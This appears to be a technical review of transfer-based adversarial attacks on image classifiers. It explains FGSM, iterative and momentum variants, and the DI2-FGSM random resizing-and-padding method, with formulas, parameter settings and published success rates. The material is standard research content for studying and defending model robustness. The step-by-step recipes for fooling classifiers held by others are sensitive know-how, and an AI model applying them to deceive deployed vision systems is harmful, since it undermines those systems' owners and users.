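# Input transformations and skip gradients in transfer-based adversarial attacks

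## How transfer attacks work, and why repeated gradient steps transfer badly

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the alteration on a model they hold, with access to all its weights, and then uses the image against a model that belongs to someone else.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) started from an earlier finding by Szegedy and others that classifiers with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial image. How often this happens depends heavily on how the attacker computes the alteration. Taking many small gradient steps instead of one large one makes the image almost certain to fool the attacker's own model but, in most of the standard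 comparisons, less likely to fool other models.

Many later methods try to make repeated gradient steps transfer better. Some transform the image at each step of the attack, for example by resizing or padding it. The skip gradient method instead weakens part of the gradient inside networks that have skip connections. All of these methods modify a few basic attacks.

### Who knows what, and what counts as success

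The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate model and wants to fool the target model. (Many papers call these the "source" and the "victim".) An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's weights and gradients, and black-box otherwise. In this literature's results tables, the "white-box" figure usually comes from testing the images on the surrogate itself, and the "black-box" figures come from testing them on models that weren't used to make the images.

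Transfer is one of several ways to attack a black-box model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, distinguishes them from score-based attacks, which search for an adversarial image using the target's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label it returns. Both of these alternatives query the target, often many times. Some attacks combine queries with transfer. Papernot and colleagues, for example, used queries to train a surrogate that imitates the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) objected in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this takes an enormous number of queries on a dataset the size of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. A pure transfer attack sends no queries while it builds the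 image, so the attacker gets no feedback and cannot tell whether another ten steps would help or hurt.

The attacker also works under a limit on how much the picture may change. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value:

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The subscript marks the max norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value. An attack can therefore change every value by up to $\epsilon$ at once, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Papers usually set $\epsilon$ to 15 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 (some rescale the pixels and write 16/255). In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept $\epsilon$ to 16 or below in most of their experiments because people see such changes as faint noise or don't notice them.

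An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand, which is much harder to transfer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy? (2018)*, a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, reports that untargeted attacks transfer far better. The results below are for untargeted attacks unless the text mentions a chosen class.

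The success rate is the share of attacked images that the tested model misclassifies. It is meaningful only if the model classified those images correctly before the attack, so *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in its tests classified correctly. Kurakin and colleagues called every output of an attack an "adversarial image", whether or not a model misclassified it. This usage is now standard, so an attack with a 15% success rate still produces an adversarial image from every picture.

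Adversarial training, the most common defence in this literature, means training a model on adversarial images to make it harder to fool.

### One step: FGSM

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, whereas a gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image $x$ to raise the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class $y$, so raising the loss lowers that probability.

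The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. The sign function reduces each entry to its sign, plus or minus one, so pixels with derivatives of 0.9 and 0.001 both move by the full $\epsilon$.

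FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, not their sizes, because the perturbation limit applies to each pixel separately. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, a perturbation $\eta$ would change it by $\sum_i \eta_i \, \partial J / \partial x_i$, with one term per pixel. The best perturbation would then change each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, which gives the FGSM formula $\eta_i = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\partial J / \partial x_i)$.

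Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why such small changes matter. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The budget $\epsilon$ does not depend on $n$, so with a few hundred thousand inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

Because deep networks are nonlinear, the gradient at the original image describes how the loss changes near that image, but it may be a poor guide once every pixel has changed by 15 levels.

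### Many steps: I-FGSM and PGD

The natural remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again from the new position, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues proposed this in the physical-world paper as the "basic iterative method"; most later authors call it I-FGSM:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)) \right\}$$

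Here $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, clipping moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the allowed range, and it also keeps values between 0 and 255. With $\epsilon = 15$, a pixel that began at 100 can end anywhere from 85 to 115, and one that began at 250 anywhere from 235 to 255.

The step size and number of steps affect an attack's results. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and ran $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, or 18.75 before rounding when $\epsilon$ is 15. They chose this formula by rule of thumb, to let the image reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. Dong and colleagues divided the budget by the number of steps $T$, so that $\alpha = \epsilon / T$. With a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6, so no pixel can exceed the budget. Ten steps is the usual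 number for untargeted attacks, according to *SoK (2023)*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix (2025)* describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point near the original image. PGD is the standard white-box test, partly because of an experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks (2017)*. The experiment started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image examined and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final loss values did not differ significantly between starting points. Repeated gradient steps therefore seem to raise the loss on the attacked model about as much as gradient-based attacks can, but this need not hold for a second model.

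### Adding momentum: MI-FGSM

Dong and colleagues added a memory of earlier gradients to I-FGSM. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$, which starts at zero, and takes the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

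The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the overall size of the gradient varies a good deal from step to step, and without the division one large gradient could swamp the total. The momentum factor $\mu$ sets the weight of the past. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is plain I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ every earlier gradient counts as much as the current one. (The original paper calls $\mu$ the "decay factor". Momentum factor is the safer name, since the skip gradient method has an unrelated decay factor of its own.)

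A two-pixel image shows the difference. Let $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, and suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(0.6, 0.4)$ at the first step and $(0.9, -0.1)$ at the second. The absolute values sum to 1 both times, so dividing by their sum leaves each gradient unchanged.

Both attacks begin with signs $(+, +)$ and raise each pixel by one. At the second step, I-FGSM uses only the current gradient, $(0.9, -0.1)$, so it steps $(+, -)$ and moves the second pixel back to where it started. The total change after two steps is $(2, 0)$. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients to get $(1.5, 0.3)$ and steps $(+, +)$ again, for a total of $(2, 2)$. The second pixel's negative gradient was too small to cancel the positive one from the first step, but it would have made the second step negative if $\mu$ had been below 0.25.

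On a linear estimate from the surrogate's gradient, I-FGSM's second step raises the loss by $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$, while the momentum step raises it by only $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Momentum gives up a little progress on the surrogate for a steadier direction. Whether this helps the attack transfer depends on whether the $-0.1$ reflected something that other models share or a local irregularity in the surrogate.

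Dong and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, using Inception-v3, one of Google's Inception family of image classifiers, as the surrogate. Success against each of three other models peaked near $\mu = 1$, and most later papers use 1.

### The puzzle in numbers

Xie and colleagues ran all three attacks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 15, a step size of 1 for the iterated attacks and $\mu = 1$. The table gives the success rates on the surrogate and on three target models that were not adversarially trained.

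| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% |

FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, fails on about a third of the images on the surrogate (the model that supplies the gradient), while I-FGSM fails on one in a thousand. Yet FGSM fools every target model more often than I-FGSM does, and ResNet-152 more than twice as often. MI-FGSM matches I-FGSM on the surrogate and beats both attacks on the targets, so a strong white-box attack doesn't necessarily transfer badly.

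Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran the attacks for their 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and Inception-v3 on 32.8%. The corresponding rates were 99.6% and 17.7% for I-FGSM, and 99.9% and 37.4% for MI-FGSM. All three did poorly against ViT, a vision transformer with a very different architecture, and ranked in the same order as on Inception-v3. MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 14.5% of images, FGSM on 11.9% and I-FGSM on 7.5%.

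FGSM does not always transfer better than I-FGSM, though. Dong and colleagues tested twelve pairs of surrogate and target among the same four networks that Xie and colleagues used, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. FGSM transferred better in ten pairs. I-FGSM transferred better in the other two, with success rates of 35.8% against 32.7% from Inception-v4 to Inception-v3, and 37.8% against 32.6% from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v3. Xie and colleagues, who used more and smaller steps and a different set of images, found that FGSM transferred better in all twelve.

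The size of the gap also depends on how transfer is measured. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports two measures for the same attacks between two copies of Inception-v3 that differed in their random initialisation. The transfer rate, measured only on images that had already fooled the surrogate, was 56% for FGSM, 46% for the basic iterative method, and 13% for a version of the iterative method that steers towards the class the model scores as least likely. The target's error rate on all the attacked images was 52% for FGSM and 51% for the basic iterative method.

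The transfer rate probably overstates how well FGSM transfers, because it counts only images that fooled the source model, and those that do so after one crude step are likely to be easy ones. The plain error rate makes the differences between attacks harder to see, because it includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway (around 22% for an Inception-v3 of that period). The figures of Xie and colleagues avoid both problems, since they count every image and all the models had classified each image correctly before the attack. These figures still show repeated steps transferring worse than a single step.

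### The usual diagnosis

Kurakin and colleagues suggested the first explanation in the same paper, that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of the specific network. They called this a "possible explanation" and said they had not studied it further.

Overfitting normally describes a model that has learned the accidents of its training data and does badly on anything new. Dong and colleagues spelled out how the idea carries over. Making an adversarial image is like training a model: the image plays the part of the weights, and the surrogate plays the part of the training data. Success on the surrogate then corresponds to training accuracy and success on an unseen target to test accuracy. (Attacking several surrogates at once would be the equivalent of collecting more data.)

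On this account, attacks transfer because different networks have similar decision boundaries around a given image, but each network also has small regions where it misclassifies images that other networks get right. I-FGSM takes the steepest available step every time and easily ends in such a region. FGSM's single large step is too coarse to find one, but for the same reason it often fails to fool even the surrogate. Xie and colleagues adopted this explanation and described FGSM as underfitting and I-FGSM as overfitting.

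There is some evidence for this. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, the success of I-FGSM against other models gradually declined, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. They also found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found related evidence when they printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. With a perturbation budget of 16 and randomly chosen pictures, this process undid 12.5% of FGSM's successes and 40.4% of those of I-FGSM, which they call the basic iterative method. They suggested that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a small disturbance destroys more easily. If so, I-FGSM's images are fragile to changes in the picture even when the model stays the same. The samples were small, however, at 102 images per condition.

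Overfitting would predict the decline with more steps, but the decline does not prove Dong and colleagues' argument, although they wrote that it did. In their design, the step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack (2022)* examines both factors and reports that I-FGSM, given enough iterations, transfers better than FGSM. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation in which each further step overfits a little more. The broader evidence is also mixed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that fewer iterations usually transfer better, whereas *SoK*, which covers twenty attacks that add various techniques to I-FGSM, found that most of them benefit from more iterations.

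Momentum may also help because a steadier direction produces a larger total perturbation, as Dong and colleagues mentioned. In the two-pixel example, I-FGSM ended at $(2, 0)$ and MI-FGSM at $(2, 2)$. Both stayed within the budget of 2 per pixel, but only MI-FGSM used it on both pixels. Some of the gain from momentum may therefore come from using more of the budget rather than from reducing overfitting. Overfitting is thus still a working hypothesis, which later studies have tried to test more directly. It has been a productive one because it suggests borrowing remedies for overfitting from ordinary training.

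In the update rules, the sign, clipping and momentum all act on the gradient after the surrogate has computed it. Computing that gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the current image through the network to produce a loss, and a backward pass, which propagates the derivative of the loss through the same layers to the pixels. An attacker who wants a gradient less tied to one network can therefore change the image that enters the surrogate or change the gradient during the backward pass.

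## Random resizing and padding (DI2-FGSM) and the transformation probability p

The Diverse Inputs Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method (DI2-FGSM, often shortened to DI or DIM), by Xie and colleagues, runs I-FGSM as usual, but at some steps it enlarges the current image a little, places it at a random position on a slightly larger canvas, and computes the gradient on that version instead. The idea comes from data augmentation, the practice of cropping, resizing or rotating training pictures so that a network doesn't fit their accidental details. If repeated gradient steps overfit the surrogate, varying the input from step to step might help for the same reason.

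### One step of the attack

The images in these experiments are 299 pixels wide and 299 high. At each step the attacker does the following:

1. Decide at random, with probability $p$, whether to transform the current image. If not, go straight to item 4.
2. Draw a whole number $r$ from 299 to 329 and resize the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels.
3. Pad the result with zeros to 330 by 330, splitting the padding at random between top and bottom and between left and right.
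4. Run the image through the surrogate and compute the loss.
5. Pass the gradient back through the surrogate, the padding and the resizing to the 299-pixel image. Move each pixel of that image by the step size and clip it to the budget.

The update rule is the one for I-FGSM with a random function $T$ around the image:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}; p), y)\right) \right\}$$

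$$T(x; p) = \begin{cases} D(x) & \text{with probability } p \\ x & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases}$$

Here $D(x)$ is the resized and padded image, with a new size and position at every step.

Suppose the attacker draws $r = 310$. That leaves 20 rows and 20 columns of padding, and a random split might put 5 of the rows at the top and 12 of the columns on the left. Counting from zero, the pixel in row 100 and column 200 of the original moves to row 104 and column 208 after resizing, and then to row 109 and column 220 after padding. The surrogate computes its features from a picture that is 4% larger and shifted, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

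The backward pass has to undo this move. Resizing only copies or blends pixels, and padding only adds a constant border, so the whole transformation has the form $D(x) = Ax + b$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x J(D(x), y) = A^{\top} \, \nabla_z J(z, y) \quad \text{at } z = D(x).$$

The attacker discards the gradient on the border and sums the gradients of each original pixel's copies. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest kind, only copies pixels, so enlarging an image from 299×299 to 310×310 pixels duplicates 11 rows and 11 columns. A pixel where a duplicated row crosses a duplicated column has four copies on the canvas, and its derivative is the sum of theirs. The resulting gradient has the same shape as the original image, so the attacker can take the sign and clip as before, and the adversarial image is still 299 pixels wide with no border.

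With momentum, the attack becomes M-DI2-FGSM. The only change to MI-FGSM is again the $T$ inside the gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}; p), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(T(x_t^{adv}; p), y)\|_1}$$

M-DI2-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM when $p = 0$, DI2-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, and I-FGSM when both are zero.

### How varied the transformed images are

An image of size $r$ leaves $330 - r$ rows of padding, which allows $331 - r$ vertical positions and the same number of horizontal ones. If the attacker allows every position, the number of patterns is

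$$\sum_{r=299}^{329} (331 - r)^2 = 11{,}439.$$

Xie and colleagues' published code, *attack.py*, produces slightly fewer combinations of size and position. It draws the top and left padding with a function that excludes its upper limit. The largest offset therefore never occurs, and at least one row of padding always remains at the bottom and one column on the right. This reduces the count to $\sum (330 - r)^2$, or 10,416, which is unlikely to matter for the results.

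The transformations are less varied than either count implies, because the code draws the size first and gives all 31 sizes the same chance. Size 329 has only one possible position, so on average one transformation in 31 uses that pattern. Each of the 961 positions for size 299 comes up on average once in 29,791 transformations. The changes are also mild, since the image grows by at most 10% and shifts by at most 30 pixels. Xie and colleagues tried other transformations, including rotation and flipping, and found that random resizing and padding transferred best.

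The code in *attack.py* scales pixel values from −1 to 1, so padding with zeros gives a mid-grey border. A reimplementation that keeps pixels between 0 and 1 would give a black one. The code also draws one size and position for the whole batch at each step, so all ten images in a default batch share them.

### The same transformation as a defence

Random resizing and padding began as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and padded it to 331 before classifying it, which allows 12,528 patterns. Inception-v3 classified 97.3% of the transformed clean images correctly, compared with 100% of the same images without the transformation.

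Random resizing and padding often made adversarial images ineffective. DeepFool, an iterated attack, cut the accuracy of plain Inception-v3 to 0%, and the transformations restored it to 98.3%. Against FGSM with a perturbation budget of 10, they raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

That comparison probably exaggerates how fragile iterated attacks are. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so its images lie only just beyond it, whereas FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget. Still, the finding suggested that attackers could use resizing too. If a slight resize undoes an adversarial image, the resized image is a hard case for the attack, and an attack that has to handle such images at every step may produce perturbations less specific to the surrogate.

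A defender applies the transformation to the finished image, with a pattern that the attacker can't know in advance. In DI2-FGSM, the attacker chooses the patterns and applies them while building the image, and the target then classifies the finished image without transforming it.

### Expectation over transformation

DI2-FGSM also resembles an older attack, expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial images and objects that keep fooling a known classifier from other angles, in other light and through a camera. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints.

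EOT optimises the average result over a chosen distribution of transformations. At each step the attacker samples transformations $t_1, \dots, t_k$ from it and follows their mean gradient, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[J(t(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(t_i(x), y).$$

Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 for their 3D objects. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with a wrapper that does the same but lets the user set the number of transformations.

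At each step, DI2-FGSM applies one randomly drawn transformation, or none, and takes the sign of the resulting gradient. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 0.9 under one of three equally likely transformations and −0.2 under each of the other two. The mean is about 0.17, so an attacker who averages over all three raises the pixel, while one who draws a single transformation lowers it two times out of three.

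Momentum narrows this gap. If M-DI2-FGSM draws each of the three once, with $\mu = 1$ and gradients of similar overall size, the running total is 0.5 and the pixel goes up. So M-DI2-FGSM does some averaging across steps, although the image changes between them. Xie and colleagues list the missing expectation step as a difference from EOT. This is fair for DI2-FGSM, but M-DI2-FGSM is closer to EOT than their description suggests.

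The aims differ more clearly: Athalye and colleagues wanted an image that keeps fooling one classifier after a transformation, and had that classifier's gradients, while Xie and colleagues wanted an image that fools a different classifier without any transformation. An attacker with full access to a randomised defence needs the first kind of image, and averaging helps to find it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that EOT cut the accuracy of the random-resizing defence to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that was the lowest its designers had reached in their own attacks.

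### Results with a single surrogate

Xie and colleagues tested the attacks with and without random resizing and padding on the same images and with the same settings, using $p = 0.5$ for the transformation. For adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, random resizing and padding raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5%, and that of I-FGSM with momentum from 36.6% to 63.9%. All four attacks fooled Inception-v3 itself on 99.9% of the images.

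The table gives the mean success rate over the three other normally trained networks, calculated from the figures for each pair.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | DI2-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI2-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 32.9% | 57.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 15.4% | 31.8% | 41.4% | 62.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 17.5% | 38.5% | 45.7% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 17.6% | 49.2% | 45.5% | 76.7% |

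Transforming the image at least doubles I-FGSM's transfer success rate from every surrogate. It helps less than momentum on the three Inception-type surrogates and slightly more on ResNet-152. From ResNet-152, the transformation alone adds 31.6 percentage points to I-FGSM, momentum alone adds 27.8, and the two together add 59.1, almost exactly the sum. From Inception-v3, the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. If both worked the same way, the second would probably add less once the first was in place, so these figures support Xie and colleagues' view that momentum and diverse inputs improve transfer in different ways.

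The transformation lowered white-box success on the surrogate only slightly, by about two points on Inception-ResNet-v2 (from 97.9% to 95.8% without momentum) and by less than half a point on the other surrogates.

The attack remained weak against adversarially trained networks. Using examples crafted on Inception-v3, M-DI2-FGSM fooled three of these networks on 7.0% to 14.3% of images, and DI2-FGSM without momentum did worse than a single FGSM step.

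Xie and colleagues found that random resizing and padding also improves the transfer of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't use the sign of the gradient. This attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term that rewards misclassification by a set margin. On 1,000 images, with up to 250 steps, adding the transformation raised the success rate from 11.4% to 33.0% when transferring from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, and from 5.7% to 16.8% when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. The surrogates misclassified practically every image with or without the transformation.

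### What the transformation probability does

Over $N$ steps, the attacker transforms the image $pN$ times on average. With ten steps and $p = 0.4$, the average is four, and about nine runs in ten have between two and six transformations. In 0.6% of runs ($0.6^{10}$), the attacker never transforms the image, so the attack is the same as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. With $p = 0.5$ and the 18 steps that the published code runs at a budget of 15, this happens about once in 262,000 runs.

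At $p = 1$, the attacker computes every gradient on a resized or shifted version of the image. Even when the attacker draws size 299, which leaves the image unscaled, padding places it inside a larger canvas. The white-box test, however, uses the image without resizing or padding.

Xie and colleagues varied $p$ from 0 to 1 on surrogate ensembles. They attacked six of their seven networks together, then tested the images on those six (white-box) and on the one left out (black-box). As $p$ rose, black-box success rose and white-box success fell. The trade-off was best at small values of $p$, where transforming a few steps raised black-box success a good deal and lowered white-box success only a little.

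This trade-off is barely visible in the single-surrogate results, because the attack has more than enough steps to fool one network even when half of the steps use altered images. Fooling six networks at once is harder, and at $p = 0.5$ DI2-FGSM succeeded on 87.7% to 93.2% of images against the surrogate ensembles, compared with 94.3% to 98.7% for I-FGSM. Xie and colleagues suggest a smaller $p$, more steps or a smaller step size to recover the lost success rate.

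Based on its sweep of $p$, "Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" recommends $p = 1$ if the target is a new network unlike any the attacker holds. If the attacker expects a mixture of new and familiar networks, the paper recommends a moderate value, chosen by setting an acceptable white-box success rate, say 90%, and taking the $p$ that transfers best while meeting it. The paper follows this advice in a test on entries from a 2017 competition, using $p = 0.4$. Three of the six models in that test were also among the surrogates.

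The common default of 0.5 is thus a compromise between white-box success and transfer to unseen models. Based on this sweep, an attacker who only wants to fool an unseen model should set $p$ to 1. But the sweep tested only ensembles, with one budget and one range of sizes, so it doesn't settle the best value for a single surrogate.

### Step count and step size

Xie and colleagues increased the number of steps from 15 to 31, with $p = 0.5$ and a step size of 1. DI2-FGSM improved throughout this range on both the surrogates and the held-out networks. M-DI2-FGSM did too, except against adversarially trained networks, where extra steps brought no further gain. Its lead over DI2-FGSM shrank as the number of steps grew.

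This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that I-FGSM transferred less well as they added steps. The results may differ because a new transformation at each step keeps the attack from overfitting to the surrogate. But Dong and colleagues also shrank the step size as they added steps, while Xie and colleagues held it at 1. With 15 steps of size 1 and a perturbation limit of 15, a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. Random transformations will often make the signs disagree, so extra steps also let the attack move pixels closer to the limit. This may also be why DI2-FGSM catches up with the momentum version, whose signs are steadier.

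In a second experiment, they changed the step size $\alpha$ and set the number of steps to $\epsilon / \alpha$, so the total distance stayed the same. Smaller steps raised white-box success for both attacks. Black-box success hardly changed for DI2-FGSM and rose for M-DI2-FGSM.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports a similar split between undefended and defended models for M-DI2-FGSM with gradient blurring added. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on undefended models by 6.9% on average. Against defended models, success rose at first and then declined, and large steps did worse than small ones. Using more steps is therefore fairly safe against undefended models but doubtful against defended ones.

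### Always transforming, with larger sizes

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) dropped $p$ and transformed the image at every step. They also used larger canvases, such as 340, 420 and 500 pixels, and shrank the padded image back to 299 before giving it to the surrogate, which removes DI2-FGSM's 330-pixel limit. In their account, that limit exists because DI2-FGSM feeds the enlarged canvas directly to a network built for 299 pixels, and a much larger input would distort the output.

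When Zou and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a larger canvas improved transfer only if they combined their transformation with the translation-invariant method, which blurs the gradient before each step. Transfer success then rose with canvas size up to about 520 pixels. With the transformation alone, or with only momentum added, it fell as the canvas grew.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to the stripes of zeros that their transformation leaves in the gradient. If a 299-pixel image is enlarged to 400 pixels, padded to 500 and shrunk back to 299, the picture itself ends up about 239 pixels wide. With nearest-neighbour resizing, at least 60 of the original rows and 60 of the columns are dropped, so their gradient is zero. Blurring removes some of the gradient's detail, and Zou and colleagues argue that a striped gradient loses less of it. They support this with pictures of blurred images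 and the opposite trends in the size sweep, but this evidence is suggestive rather than a direct test.

Combined with the blur and momentum, the new transformation beat the original one by 0.8 to 13.7 points in all 24 pairings of four surrogates and six defended models. For example, attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to an adversarially trained Inception-v3 succeeded 59.1% of the time, up from 46.6%. When Zou and colleagues attacked all four surrogates together, the difference was less than two points in either direction. Since they changed the probability, the canvas and the final size at once, it's unclear how much of the gain came from setting $p$ to 1.

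### Values in other papers and in code

Later implementations of DI2-FGSM use different values of $p$. Liu and Lyu (2024) set $p = 0.7$ for their DI2-FGSM baseline in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*. A PyTorch version in Awesome-DAVIAN's *Diversity Input Method*, a student review of the attack, keeps $p = 0.5$.

| Source | $p$ | Steps | Budget (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
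| Xie and colleagues, main tests | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Xie and colleagues, competition test | 0.4 | 10 | 4, 8, 12 or 16 |
| *attack.py*, defaults | 0.5 | 20 | 16 |
| Zou and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Liu and Lyu | 0.7 | 10 | about 18 |
| Awesome-DAVIAN, defaults | 0.5 | 20 | 8 |

The same $p$ can produce quite different attacks because the effect of the padding depends on image size. The PyTorch version pads by 31 pixels by default, much as the original does, but its example uses images only 32 pixels wide. This padding adds about a tenth to the width of an ImageNet image and nearly doubles the width of a 32-pixel one.

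Some implementations never transform the image. The iterated attack in Huawei's MindArmour library (2019) transforms the input only if there is a global variable named "self.prob". In Python, `self.prob` refers to a property of an object, not a global variable, so the check ordinarily fails and the attack runs as though $p$ were 0. A user can catch this kind of error by running the attack at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and checking that the images differ.

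In *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method*, Milton (2018) replaced the resizing and padding with crops, blurs, rotations and contrast changes for a face-recognition contest. The entry scored 1.404 against a baseline of 1.407 (lower is better). This small improvement suggests that the ImageNet gains depend on the particular transformation and task.

### Targeted attacks

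Liu and Lyu crafted images to be classified as a randomly chosen class, then measured how often the target model was wrong and how often it gave the chosen label. Images crafted on ResNet-50 with diverse inputs fooled DenseNet-121 57.6% of the time but produced the chosen label only 9.7% of the time, compared with 30.7% and 1.2% for MI-FGSM. On ResNet-50 itself, diverse inputs lowered targeted success from 97.8% to 93.4%, so this experiment also shows the trade-off between white-box and black-box success.

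Ten steps are too few for targeted attacks. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) combines diverse inputs, momentum and gradient blurring with a loss that directly raises the surrogate's score for the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate against the easiest of three target models was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Against the hardest, it rose from 3.1% to 10.9%. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) also reports results at 20, 100 and 300 steps. The budget and step size stay in the usual range, such as the 16 and 2 used in *Everywhere Attack* (2025).

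The form of the resizing matters too. *RaPA* (2025) compares ordinary diverse inputs with a resized variant in targeted attacks crafted on ResNet-50. Excluding ResNet-50, the mean success rate over nine target models was 35.2% for the ordinary transformation and 57.6% for the resized one. The difference was largest on Inception-ResNet-v2, where success rose from 13.5% to 47.8%.

The evidence for using a different $p$ is much weaker than the evidence that targeted attacks need many more steps. Liu and Lyu use 0.7, which is higher than the usual default, but they report it as a setting and not as the result of a comparison.

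## Other input transformations and how they compare

Later attacks keep the structure of DI2-FGSM but change the image in other ways before the surrogate computes the gradient. Some shift, darken or tilt the whole image, some blend in other images, and some cut it into pieces and alter each piece. Most also compute many gradients at each step, where DI2-FGSM computes one. The extra gradients improve transfer but take more computation, so published comparisons are often between attacks that use very different amounts of it. All the success rates below come from attacks that use momentum.

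### One random copy or an average over many

DI2-FGSM uses the gradient from one randomly transformed copy of the input, while its successors typically average the gradients from $N$ transformed copies, as expectation over transformation does. The mean, $\bar g$, then replaces the single gradient in the MI-FGSM update.

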